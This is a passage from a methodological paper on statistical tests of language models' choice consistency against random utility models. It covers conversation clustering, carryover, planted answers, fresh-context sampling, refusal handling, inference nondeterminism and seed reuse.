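Longer memory is a bigger concern. *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence* (2026) checked the formula by simulation on a chain that either keeps its current state or draws a new one. At a correlation of 0.9, the measured factor was 19.56, against a predicted 19.0. But the paper notes that the formula is not exact for every chain and every statistic. A language model's next answer can depend on all its earlier ones, as when Gemini avoided digits it had used recently. The experimenter must then add up the correlations at every lag, because the lag-one correlation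 does not determine the rest.

Negative correlation hides real violations. If a model tends to switch answers, its frequencies scatter less than those from independent draws, so an i.i.d. test is too conservative. Suppose each of the three probabilities round a cycle is 0.7, so their sum is 2.1, and the experimenter collects 100 answers per pair with r = −0.4. A one-sided 5 per cent test would detect the violation 61 per cent of the time with the correct standard error, but 28 per cent of the time with the i.i.d. standard error.

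### Draws grouped into conversations

Experimenters who sample in conversations usually run several of them. It is then simpler to work with the within-conversation correlation c, the average correlation between two answers to the same menu in the same conversation. If each conversation contributes m answers, the variance grows by

1 + (m − 1)c.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect and developed it for samples in which respondents come in groups, such as households from the same street. If m = 20 and c = 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so 1,000 answers from 50 conversations give as much information as about 149 independent ones. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes, confidence intervals widen by the square root of the factor, here about 2.6. The two-sided test from the table would wrongly reject about 45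 per cent of the time.

Longer conversations cannot make up for this, because the answers in one conversation are never worth more than 1/c independent draws, which is about 3.3 when c is 0.3. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula by which, at that value of c, it takes 21 answers from one conversation to match three independent draws. Using more conversations does help. Splitting the same 1,000 answers into 200 conversations of five makes them worth about 455 independent draws.

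In practice, c has to be estimated from data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no inflation from clustering in people's comparisons of chatbot replies. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models mention individual people, found much more. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the correlation within a prompt was 0.258. This gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The answers are grouped by prompt, so the correlation reflects differences between prompts and need not involve carryover, but the design effect is calculated the same way.

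An experimenter should estimate c separately for each menu. If the model nearly always picks A from one menu and nearly always picks D from another, answers to the same menu will agree far more than answers to different menus, even if all the draws are independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a similar problem with repeated judgements by language models. Two models' judgements seemed much more strongly correlated than the other models' until the analysis separated correct from incorrect items.

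Replacing n with the effective sample size in a standard test is also risky. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the choice probability varies from group to group. Another option is to resample whole conversations in the bootstrap, so that every artificial data set keeps the dependence within each conversation.

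Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show that a standard test can fail badly on real language model data and that a clustered test can work well. They gave ten Mistral and Qwen models the profiles of imaginary shoppers and asked whether each shopper would buy a product that a customer had described. To check for false alarms, they split 50 paraphrases of "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" into two sets and tested whether the shoppers preferred one set to the other. Both sets described the same product, so every rejection was an error.

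The sign test, which treats shoppers as independent, had a nominal error rate of 5 per cent. With 50 shoppers, it wrongly rejected the null hypothesis between 31 and 72 per cent of the time for nine of the ten models; the tenth always answered yes. The shoppers were not independent because they all saw the same paraphrases, and a given wording tended to push them in the same direction. Helm and Priebe then averaged the difference over shoppers for each paraphrase and compared the overall difference with what random sign changes of these averages would produce. This test wrongly rejected between 2 and 8 per cent of the time.

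Adding paraphrases also helped far more than adding repetitions. When the researchers compared sneakers with boots using 50 shoppers and the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, five paraphrases with 20 repetitions each detected a difference in 49 per cent of trials, while 20 paraphrases with five repetitions each detected one in every trial. Part of this gain probably comes from the test itself. Five averages allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. A comparable test on conversations would need at least six conversations to be able to reject at the 5 per cent level.

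### When carryover moves the probabilities

All these calculations assume that answers within a conversation have, on average, the same probability as answers from fresh contexts. *A Point on Discrete versus Continuous State-Space Markov Chains* (2024) notes that the observed frequency is unbiased when a two-state chain is stationary. The chain is not stationary if the model's first answer follows one probability and its later answers drift towards another.

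Pallikari and Papasimakis (2008), in *Markovian Memory Embedded in Two-State Natural Processes*, show when a chain drifts in this way. Let a be the probability of staying with the first option and b the probability of staying with the second. In the long run the first option's share is

(1 − b) / (2 − a − b).

If a equals b, the share is one-half no matter how often the model repeats its previous choice. If a is 0.88 and b is 0.5, the share is 0.81.

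In a constructed example, this produces a false violation. An indifferent model sees each pair 20 times in a conversation, always listed as A–B, B–C and C–A. Its first answer for each pair is equally likely to be either option. After that, it repeats its previous choice 88 per cent of the time if that was the first-listed option and 50 per cent of the time if it was the second-listed option. Over 20 answers, the first-listed option's share averages 0.78. The three shares around the cycle therefore sum to about 2.35, although fresh contexts would give 1.5.

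Even a clustered test would reject with enough conversations. That rejection would be correct about the frequencies in these conversations, which do exceed the limit, but it would be a mistake to attribute the excess to the preferences the model shows in a fresh context. Shuffling the listing order between conversations would remove this particular shift, but not one tied to the laptops themselves rather than to their positions in the list.

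Shifted probabilities can also hide a violation. In another constructed example, a model in fresh contexts picks A over B, B over C and C over A 90 per cent of the time each. These probabilities sum to 2.7, a large violation. The experimenter then asks about all three pairs once per conversation, in random order. The model gives its first two answers as it would in fresh contexts. If those answers imply a third by transitivity, it gives the implied answer. Otherwise, it answers the third question as it would in a fresh context.

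Say the first two pairs are A–B and B–C. Three things can happen:

- With probability 0.81, the model picks A over B and B over C. It must then pick A over C, against the cycle.
- With probability 0.18, exactly one answer follows the cycle. Nothing is implied about the third pair, and the model picks C over A 90 per cent of the time.
- With probability 0.01, neither answer follows the cycle. The model has picked C over B and B over A, so it must pick C over A.

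The third answer therefore follows the cycle with probability 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.172. The sum falls to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.172 = 1.972, and the test passes. The other orders give the same sum by symmetry. Randomizing the order spreads the shift over the three pairs without reducing it, so each pair shows a frequency of about 0.66 and none stands out.

No amount of data would reveal this violation through the sum, because each conversation now follows a single ranking and the observed sum can never exceed 2. The first answer in each conversation is still a fresh-context draw, and the first answers alone would give a sum of 2.7, but the experimenter would have to discard two-thirds of the data to see the violation this way.

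How consistent must the model be to hide a violation? Let p be the fresh-context probability of each choice in the cycle, and s the share of implied cases in which the model deliberately gives the implied answer. In the remaining cases it answers as in a fresh context. The sum is then

3p − s(p³ − (1 − p)³).

| Fresh-context probability p | Sum in fresh contexts | Sum with full consistency | Share s that hides the violation |
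|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.972 | 96% |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.844 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.784 | 32% |

A moderate tendency toward consistency is enough to hide a mild violation, but an extreme one disappears only if the model is almost perfectly consistent. At p = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the sum is still 2.34, so the test would detect the violation but understate its size. The carryover experiments do not show how strong this tendency is in language models.

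### Cycles that cancel in the average

In another constructed example, a model follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in half of its conversations and the reverse cycle in the other half. Every conversation is intransitive, but across all conversations the model chooses each option in a pair half the time. The three choice probabilities therefore sum to 1.5 in both directions, and the model passes the test comfortably.

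The test misses these cycles because it uses only each pair's average, not which answers occurred together. Clustering or adding more conversations will not expose them. The frequencies may exactly match those in fresh contexts.

Birnbaum gives a less symmetrical example with 100 rounds of three comparisons. One cycle appears in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in 34. Each choice in the first cycle therefore has a frequency of 0.66, and the three frequencies sum to 1.98, which satisfies the triangle inequality. The frequencies are almost the same in a second data set, where 33 rounds follow the ranking ABC, 33 follow CAB and 34 follow BCA. A test on pairwise frequencies can't distinguish the two data sets, even though no round in the first is transitive and every round in the second is.

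Birnbaum's remedy is to count whole response patterns. In another invented data set of 200 rounds, the three frequencies sum to 1.99, so the triangle inequality again holds. But one cyclic pattern occurs 71 times, while independent answers with the same frequencies would produce it about 55 times. A chi-squared test over all eight patterns rejects independence. Birnbaum then fits a true-and-error model, in which the agent has fixed preferences within each round and makes independent mistakes. The model fits well if about two-thirds of the rounds have truly cyclic preferences, but he finds no acceptable fit with transitive preferences alone.

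These examples show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Birnbaum found little evidence of intransitive preferences in the human data he reviewed. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the standard approach in *Reply* and objected that two statistics Birnbaum had proposed for detecting dependence had unknown error rates. Birnbaum (2013) says in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* that they nevertheless conceded that tests on frequencies give the wrong diagnosis in his hypothetical examples.

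The cancelling cycles also show that one data set can have several effective sample sizes. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 rows of document data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. With 100 conversations that each cover every pair once, the model with cancelling cycles gives 100 independent answers to each pair. But within each conversation, either all three answers agree with a given cycle or none do, which triples the variance of their sum. For testing the triangle inequality, the 100 conversations are therefore equivalent to only about 33 sets of independent answers. Resampling whole conversations accounts for this dependence, but correcting each frequency separately does not.

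Fresh-context draws give no patterns to count, because the three answers come from separate requests and any grouping into rounds is arbitrary. The model with cancelling cycles therefore can't be distinguished from one that chooses by coin toss. Conversations do give patterns, but carryover helps to produce them. A model that makes its third answer fit the first two will show only transitive patterns, even if its fresh-context probabilities sum to 2.7.

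## Choosing between fresh contexts and conversations

A language model's choice probabilities can differ between sampling conditions, so an experimenter has to decide which conditions to test before collecting any data. The experimenter could ask the model a single question without any other task. They could also test its answers in a stated deployment setting, for example while it writes a product review or shops for a user, or its behaviour over a whole conversation, in which it makes several choices and can see the earlier ones.

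Whether the experimenter uses fresh contexts or a single conversation, the conditions must be the same for every menu. Suppose a model always follows the ranking ABC when it writes a news article, BCA when it writes a school essay and CAB when it writes a video script. An experimenter asks about A and B in the article, B and C in the essay, and C and A in the script. The model always picks A in the first pair, B in the second and C in the third. The frequencies of these choices sum to 3, the largest possible violation of the triangle inequality, even though the model follows a transitive ranking in each setting. If the experimenter had asked about all three pairs equally often in all three settings, the sum would have been 2, which the RUM allows.

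### Separate requests share no state

Fresh-context draws are independent because nothing from one reply reaches the next request unless someone puts it in the next prompt. Each reply depends on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt, the decoding settings and the random numbers that the sampler draws. If the weights, prompt and settings stay the same, the replies are therefore i.i.d. by construction, and their order does not matter.

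A commercial service can add stored material to the prompt, so that the context is no longer fresh. Şenol guarded against this by sending the whole context with each request and turning off the server's memory, retrieval and prompt rewriting.

The lack of shared state also limits what a successful test means. A RUM is usually interpreted as describing an agent that draws a ranking and then chooses from it, and a person might keep the same ranking for an afternoon. A language model has nowhere to store a ranking between requests. If it forms one at all in a fresh context, for example in the reasoning it writes before its answer, that ranking is lost when the request ends.

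The test remains valid because a random utility model restricts only the choice probabilities. Passing it shows that a stable distribution over rankings could have produced these probabilities, but the language model may never have used a ranking.

### An empty context is also a context

The main objection to fresh contexts is that people rarely send a model a single question with no other context, so its answer to one may poorly predict what it chooses in the middle of a task.

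Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured how much the task matters. They asked five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare 15 countries two at a time on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were more factual. Each model received the question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. They ran each comparison 20 times in each order of the two countries, at temperature 1 without truncation, which gave 126,000 choices per model.

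For each model, trait and pair of settings, the researchers tested whether the choices differed. They found a significant difference in 37 per cent of the 300 tests. The share was higher for matters of taste (40 per cent) than for factual traits (31 per cent), and it ranged across models from 15 of 60 tests for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude.

They also ran two controls on Llama-3.3-70B, where the setting had made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests. Rewording the prompt made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. The test could easily miss an effect of temperature, though, because it checks for a shift in a common direction across country pairs. Lowering the temperature tends to push probabilities away from one-half, up for some pairs and down for others.

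In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving animals or preventing deaths. The broad order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Exchange rates between outcomes, such as how much money was worth one life to the model, also varied. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

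Trhlik and colleagues conclude that "no context" is itself a context, so the bare question was not a neutral baseline. On the taste questions, all five models leaned more towards countries of the Global North with the bare question than they did on average across settings. Their reasoning was also the most hedged in this setting. The bare question still came with a system message that told the model to pick a winner and never call a tie. Trhlik and colleagues also cite a system card in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that pairwise preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how, although that test covered one model family and a narrow scenario.

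None of this shows that any model violates a RUM. For the 50 outcomes, the researchers fitted Thurstone's independent-noise model separately in each setting. They therefore treated inconsistent answers as noise and did not test whether a stable distribution over rankings could explain them. They also cannot tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected changed. For example, a model that writes a Reddit post may choose what it thinks a Reddit user would choose.

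A random utility test that reuses the country data should use the unfiltered choices. The main significance test kept only the roughly 80 per cent of trials in which the model named the same country in both orders, and this filter exaggerates the majority choice. If the model independently picks A with probability p in each order, the share of A among the consistent trials is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). The agent with three equally weighted rankings picks each option over the next in its cycle two-thirds of the time. The filter would raise each of these shares to 0.8 and their sum from 2 to 2.4, so an agent that satisfies the RUM would appear to violate it.

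Because a model's choices depend on the setting, the prompt needs care, but this is not a reason to sample in conversations. A fresh context contains no earlier choice, but it can still include a system message, a task and a description of the user. To test a shopping assistant, for example, the experimenter can put the same shopping task in every request and keep the draws independent. The result applies to that setting and may not hold in others.

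### What only a conversation can show

A user who asks an assistant to compare A with B, B with C and A with C in one session may want to know whether the three answers will be consistent. Fresh-context draws cannot show this, because they don't reveal which answers occur together. Joint patterns of answers within a session can also show cycles in opposite directions that average out in the choice frequencies.

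People seem to carry preferences through a session. Birnbaum reports that in his experiments with Jeffrey Bahra, 18 of 136 participants at least once reversed all 20 of their choices from one block of questions to another. If the answers were independent, a complete reversal would have a probability of less than one in a million. More plausibly, these people had changed their minds between blocks.

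A language model has no comparable state when a conversation begins. Conversations that open with the same prompt, model and settings are identical until the sampler draws the first token. Any ranking that governs the rest of a conversation must come from the text the model has already written in it. For example, the model might write in its first reply that battery life matters most, and then choose by battery life throughout. So consistent answers can show that one ranking governed a conversation, but not that the model held that ranking before the conversation started.

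The prompts can also make conversations differ from the start. If half the prompts describe a user who travels and the other half describe a user who plays games, the model may rank the options differently in the two halves, even if it doesn't use its earlier answers.

### Three ways to collect conversational data

The most direct design treats each conversation as one observation. The model chooses from every menu in each conversation, and the experimenter records the complete pattern of choices. This works best with few menus. Three pairs give eight possible patterns, but ten pairs give 1,024, most of which would appear rarely or never in a few hundred conversations. The experimenter should randomise the order of the menus, because the model makes each choice with all its earlier answers in context.

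To study how the model chooses in the middle of a conversation, a better design analyses one target choice after a randomised history. For example, the experimenter might have the model choose among other products for ten turns and then present one randomly selected laptop menu. Each conversation contributes only one analysed answer, so these answers are independent. The products in the history should usually be unrelated to laptops, so that the earlier choices do not imply an answer to the target menu.

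A version that takes less computation stores each history and continues a separate copy of it with each laptop menu. The copies cannot influence each other, but they share a history, so the experimenter must cluster the answers by history. Adding histories usually helps more than drawing more answers from each one, for the same reason that extra paraphrases helped more than extra repetitions in Helm and Priebe's experiment.

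The triangle inequality still applies to probabilities averaged over histories, provided that every menu has the same mix of histories. If the model satisfies the RUM after each history, its average choice probabilities satisfy it too. So if the averages violate the inequality, the model violates the RUM after at least one history. A pass is weaker evidence, because violations after different histories can cancel out.

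In the third design, the experimenter writes a previous choice into the conversation, picking A or B at random, and compares the model's next choices in the two cases.

### What planted answers identify

Suppose a model that chose A earlier in a conversation is more likely to choose A again. The earlier choice may have caused the later one, or both may reflect something else about that conversation.

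Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, faced the same problem with married women's employment. Women who had worked in the past were more likely to work later. Past work may have changed their later choices, for example by giving them skills. Heckman calls this effect true state dependence. Alternatively, the women may have differed in lasting ways that the data did not record, which economists call persistent heterogeneity. Past work would then predict later work without affecting it.

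Heckman illustrates the two explanations with urns of red and black balls. Under heterogeneity, each person has an urn with a different mix and puts every ball back after drawing it. Past draws help to predict future ones only because they indicate what the urn contains. Under state dependence, everyone starts with the same mix, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. Heckman found that past employment affected later employment among women past their childbearing years, even after he allowed for differences between the women. But methods that handled those differences poorly greatly overstated the effect.

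Pooling prompts can cause the same mistake with a language model. Suppose the model picks A 90 per cent of the time with one system message and 10 per cent with another, and its answers are independent under each. If the experimenter pools equal numbers of conversations from each, the next choice is A 82 per cent of the time after an A and 18 per cent of the time after a B. This gives an apparent autocorrelation of 0.64 even though there is no carryover.

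Heckman's remedy for people is to follow each person over time and allow each a different baseline. For a language model, this means estimating carryover separately for each prompt.

Heckman also describes an urn whose contents change gradually at random, whatever the person draws. Successive draws then resemble each other without influencing each other. Neighbouring questions were similar in the conversations that Simhi and colleagues built, which may have had the same effect.

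Observation alone cannot always separate the two explanations. In the classic version of the second urn, called the Pólya urn, each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, every sequence of draws has the same probability as it would if each person had an urn with a fixed mix and all mixes were equally likely, so we could not distinguish the two cases however many sequences we observed. We could distinguish them by adding a red ball to the urn by hand, because later draws would then be more likely to be red.

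A planted answer works like that extra ball. Its effect is

P(A, given a planted A) − P(A, given a planted B).

In the example with two system messages, this difference would be zero, because random assignment gives both kinds of planted answer the same mix of messages. A nonzero difference means the answer in the context changes the next choice, which is state dependence. For people, a false record of an earlier choice differs from a real memory, but a language model given exactly the same text has the same next-token probabilities whether it or the experimenter wrote that text.

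This equivalence fails if the planted text differs from what the model would have written, for example by leaving out the reasoning that normally precedes an answer. Some planted histories may also be rare in real conversations. If the model picks A first in 98 per cent of conversations, half of the planted histories represent only 2 per cent of real ones. The experimenter can estimate the effect of carryover in ordinary conversations by weighting the two histories by how often the model produces them. A control with the earlier menu but no answer, like Şenol's condition without the model's own replies, helps to separate the effect of the answer from that of the question.

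In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) use a related design for moral choices. In one example, the model acts as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before the decision, the prompt describes something good, neutral or bad that Alex did earlier. The researchers paired 120 sets of such histories with 120 decisions to make 360 combinations, and presented each combination with all three kinds of history. They read the model's probabilities for the three answers directly and rotated the labels so that a bias toward one label could not be mistaken for a moral preference.

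La Cava and Tagarelli report that the histories systematically changed the later choices. Every decision appeared with every kind of history, so differences between decisions cannot explain the effect. But the prompts described a character's behaviour instead of showing the model its own earlier answers, so the result does not measure the carryover that would affect a random utility test.

Removing a real history is another option, but it usually removes several things at once. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested an agent that repeatedly chose which candidates to examine next. With its record of earlier candidates in the prompt, the agent fell about halfway between reasoning models, which avoided uncertain options, and statistical selection methods. Without the record, it accepted about as much uncertainty as Thompson sampling, a standard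 statistical method that balances exploring new options against using known good ones. The record evidently influenced the agent's choices, but the influence could have come from the data about the candidates or from the agent's past selections, since the record contained both. Planting different past selections alongside the same data would separate the two effects.

### Birnbaum's true-and-error model

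To test whether the choices in a session come from one ranking, the experimenter must distinguish changes of preference from mistakes. Birnbaum's true-and-error model does this by assuming that preferences stay fixed within a session but may change between sessions, and that errors are independent and occur less than half the time. Each menu appears at least twice per session, so the experimenter can estimate the error rate from how often answers to the same menu differ.

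Let p be the probability that the agent truly prefers A to B in a given session, and e the probability of an error. The two answers then have the probabilities

P(A, then A) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(A, then B) = P(B, then A) = e(1 − e)

P(B, then B) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)².

In an example from Birnbaum, p is 0.63 and e is 0.11. The agent picks A about 60 per cent of the time, so independent answers would both be A in 36 per cent of sessions. Under the model, both are A in 50 per cent, because the two answers share a preference even though their errors are independent.

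With three pairs, the model assigns a probability to each of the eight possible preference patterns and an error rate to each pair. To test transitivity, Birnbaum sets the probabilities of the two cyclic patterns to zero and checks whether the fit becomes significantly worse. He illustrates this with four invented data sets of 100 rounds each. In all four, each choice around the cycle has a frequency of 0.6, so the three frequencies sum to 1.8 and the triangle inequality holds.

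| Data set | Rounds with a cycle | Rounds with the same pattern both times | Birnbaum's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 55 | Transitive preferences that change between rounds |
| 2 | 73 | 55 | Cyclic preferences throughout |
| 3 | 41 | 55 | A mixture of transitive and cyclic preferences |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | Independent answers, so the question stays open |

Carryover can break the assumption that errors are independent, because an early error may lead to later answers that agree with it. This sometimes shows up as a poor fit. Birnbaum gives another example in which the model fits badly because the errors cluster. Only 4 of 100 rounds contain a cycle, but the agent gives the same pattern twice in only 18.

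Simple repetition is harder to detect. Suppose a language model has no preference between A and B, picks at random the first time, and repeats that answer 90 per cent of the time when offered the same menu again. Both answers are then A in 45 per cent of conversations and B in 45 per cent, while AB and BA each occur in 5 per cent. The true-and-error model fits these figures perfectly with p = 0.5 and an error rate of about 5 per cent, so a researcher using it would conclude that the indifferent language model had a firm preference in every conversation.

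The model fits any pair of answers that agree at least as often as independent answers would, as long as A is chosen equally often both times.

Presenting each menu three times gives a better check. If errors are independent, a single B among three answers should be equally likely in each position. A language model that repeats its latest answer 90 per cent of the time would produce AAB nine times as often as ABA. But a language model that behaves like Pólya's urn would pass this check, and the true-and-error model would fit its answers to three presentations exactly, with an error rate of about 21 per cent.

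A language model's earlier answers remain in its context word for word, however many questions follow, so the unrelated questions that Birnbaum puts between repeated menus do not stop those answers from influencing later choices. The experimenter should therefore combine the true-and-error model with planted answers. If changing a planted answer changes the language model's next choice, part of the consistency counted as a fixed preference in the true-and-error model is carryover from earlier answers.

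The choice of design depends on the question:

| Question | Design | Unit of analysis | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do answers to a single question fit a RUM? | Fresh contexts with one plain prompt | Request | Whether the result holds in actual use |
| Do choices in a particular deployment setting fit a RUM? | Fresh contexts with the same task in every prompt | Request, or prompt wording if there are several | Whether the result holds in other settings |
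| Do choices in the middle of a conversation fit a RUM? | One target choice after a randomised history | Conversation, or history if several draws share one | Whether violations after different histories cancel |
| Does one ranking govern a whole session? | Every menu at least three times per conversation, with a count of response patterns | Conversation | Whether the ranking existed before the first answer |
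| Do earlier answers change later ones? | Planted answers assigned at random, with a no-answer control | Conversation | How large the effect is in ordinary conversations |

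## Drawing choices in fresh contexts, step by step

Asking for each choice in a new request removes carryover from earlier answers. The experimenter can still reintroduce dependence or bias through how they set seeds, order requests, handle refusals, or average results.

### The procedure

1. Choose the options, menus, question wording, system prompt, model version and decoding settings, and keep them fixed until the end.
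2. List every combination of menu, option order and option labels. Three pairs, two orders and two ways of assigning the labels "1" and "2" make 12 combinations.
3. Arrange the requests in blocks that each contain every combination once, and shuffle the order within each block.
4. Ask for one choice per request. Include no earlier messages, and turn off memory, retrieval, stored sessions and automatic prompt rewriting.
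5. Give every request its own random seed.
6. Save the full request, the raw reply, the time, the seed and the model identifier before scoring anything. Keep refusals and replies that name no option.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) sampled in a similar way, sending up to 20 separate requests per prompt with no shared history, state or seed. Each reply gave a probability distribution over 300 airports instead of a single choice, but the same method works for choices.

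A model's name often doesn't identify its exact version. For each of their ten Llama models, Song and colleagues recorded a revision ID that identifies the exact files they used. With a commercial service, a dated version name is usually the closest equivalent. Şenol stored every raw reply before scoring it and never overwrote it, so later changes to the scoring rules cannot alter the data.

### Option order and labels

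Models can favour a label regardless of what it stands for. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. With the options in their original order, Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81 per cent of its replies. It was accurate when the correct answer was A, and did worse than random guessing when it was any other letter.

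Putting each option first in exactly half of the requests is better than randomising the order each time. With random ordering, one of the two options will come first in at least 14 of 20 requests in about one experiment in nine. It also helps to vary labels separately from positions. If the laptop listed first is always labelled "1", the experimenter can't tell whether the model favours the first position or the label.

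### Refusals and unreadable replies

Dropping refusals can create a violation, just as keeping only the answers that agree in both orders can. Suppose the agent with three equally weighted rankings refuses half the time when it would have made the less common choice. The more common choice then makes up (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/6) = 0.8 of the remaining answers, and the sum again rises from 2 to 2.4.

The experimenter can guard against this by counting every refusal as a choice against the suspected cycle. In the example, this brings the sum back to exactly 2. If a sum counted this way still exceeds 2 by more than sampling error, the refusals cannot explain the violation.

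The experimenter should report the rate of unreadable replies for each menu, because a low overall rate can be misleading. In Ali's data, only 1.3 per cent of 48,000 replies were unreadable, but they affected 217 of the 500 questions.

Some base models produced unusable text, so Song and colleagues restricted the models to a one-token answer. This guarantees a choice but prevents the model from reasoning first and hides any tendency to refuse. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of the labels "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to 1. The labels' combined probability averaged between 0.984 and 0.9999, depending on the model, so the rescaling discarded little.

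### Independent draws from a changing model

Independent draws need not be identically distributed. Suppose a model always follows the ranking ABC, and the provider then replaces it with a version that always follows CBA. An experimenter who asks about A–B and B–C before the update, and about C–A after it, will find A over B, B over C and C over A every time. These three choice frequencies sum to 3, although both versions are transitive and no draw affected another.

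Pinning the version reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Citing other researchers' work, Żatuchin (2026) warns in *The Dice Roll Method* that providers can change numerical precision, safety filters or request routing without changing the version name.

Shuffled blocks keep the menus comparable because each menu is shown to nearly the same mix of model versions. If half the blocks in the example came before the update and half after, each frequency would be one-half and the sum would be 1.5. The result would describe the average model over the collection period. The recorded times also let researchers check for drift later.

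Drift doesn't make the usual standard error too small if the draws are independent. Let the choice probability at draw t be pₜ, with average p. The variance of the frequency is then

p(1 − p)/n − (average of (pₜ − p)²)/n,

which is at most the i.i.d. value.

### Numerical nondeterminism

Even with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, a server may not compute exactly the same token probabilities twice. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process several users' requests together in a batch to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that the small differences pass through the network to the token probabilities.

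Server load can affect an answer because users do not control which other requests share their batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises an argument by researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that many of the model's calculations give the same result for the same batch. Setting a seed fixes the random numbers used for sampling but does not remove the variation caused by batching. The same researchers published code whose results do not depend on the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt it.

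Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on token probabilities by running prompts 50 times on a single processor, in batches of 2 to 16 with other randomly chosen prompts. About 90 per cent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent across runs, while about 1 per cent varied by 5 per cent. But most of the probabilities were close to zero, where little variation is possible. The effect was much larger for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with batch size.

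The formula for choice probabilities explains this pattern. With two options, a small change d in the gap between their token scores changes the probability p of choosing one of them by about p(1 − p)d. This is 0.25d at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01d at p = 0.99. Random utility tests often involve probabilities in the middle range, where the change is largest.

Even there, the effect is usually small compared with sampling error. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the top token's probability had an average standard deviation of about 0.003 to 0.006 in a common 16-bit number format, for four models on competition mathematics problems. If the disturbances to the probability are independent across requests, the draws remain i.i.d. and the usual standard error is correct. If all 2,000 requests for a menu share one disturbance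 with a standard deviation of 0.005, the standard error at p = 0.5 rises only from 0.0112 to 0.0122.

Numerical differences matter more in three cases:

- At temperature zero, the model always gives the more probable answer. If the two probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny disturbance can reverse the answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different text alone and in a batch for this reason.
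- When a model reasons at length before choosing, small differences at many tokens can add up.
- A result close to the limit can change from a pass to a failure. Ali ran his 24 models twice with settings meant to make them deterministic, and only 6 of 48,000 chosen options differed. This was still enough to move one of his test statistics across its threshold.

Wasson and colleagues state that a model gives identical probabilities every time it receives the same prompt. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that this is only approximately true when the model runs on a shared server. An experimenter who reads probabilities directly should therefore read each one several times, particularly if the result lies near the boundary of the RUM.

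### Why reusing seeds couples the menus

A seed is the number that determines the sampler's sequence of random numbers. Song and colleagues used the same ten seeds for every prompt, resetting the seed before each of their 60,000 trials. They describe the result as a memoryless environment in which one choice does not influence another. That is true, but answers can still be dependent if they share the same random numbers.

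For a one-token answer, the dependence follows from the sampling rule. Ali describes a common sampler that draws one exponentially distributed random number for each token, divides the token's probability by it, and outputs the token with the largest result. Suppose the model puts probability p on the label "1" and 1 − p on the label "2". Let E₁ and E₂ be their random numbers. The sampler outputs "1" if

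p/E₁ > (1 − p)/E₂,

which we can rearrange as

u < p, where u = E₁ / (E₁ + E₂).

The number u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the model answers "1" with the correct probability, p. But E₁ and E₂ depend only on the seed, so every prompt with the same seed and labels has the same u. If u is 0.2, the model answers "1" to every menu where p is above 0.2.

If two menus have probabilities p and q of the answer "1", separate seeds give the two answers a covariance of zero. A shared seed gives them a covariance of

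min(p, q) − pq,

which is positive unless one of the probabilities is 0 or 1. At p = q = 0.5 it reaches its maximum, and the two answers are always the same.

Suppose a model has no preference among laptops A, B and C and no position bias. The first-listed laptop is always labelled "1", and the experimenter uses ten seeds. The table gives the chance that the frequencies of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A sum to more than 2, or that the three reverse frequencies do.

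| Seeds | Listing of the pairs | Chance of a sum above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New seed for every request | Any | 4% |
| Same ten seeds for every pair | A–B, B–C, C–A | 34% |
| Same ten seeds for every pair | A–B, B–C, A–C | 0% |
| Same ten seeds for every pair | Each pair in both orders | 0% |

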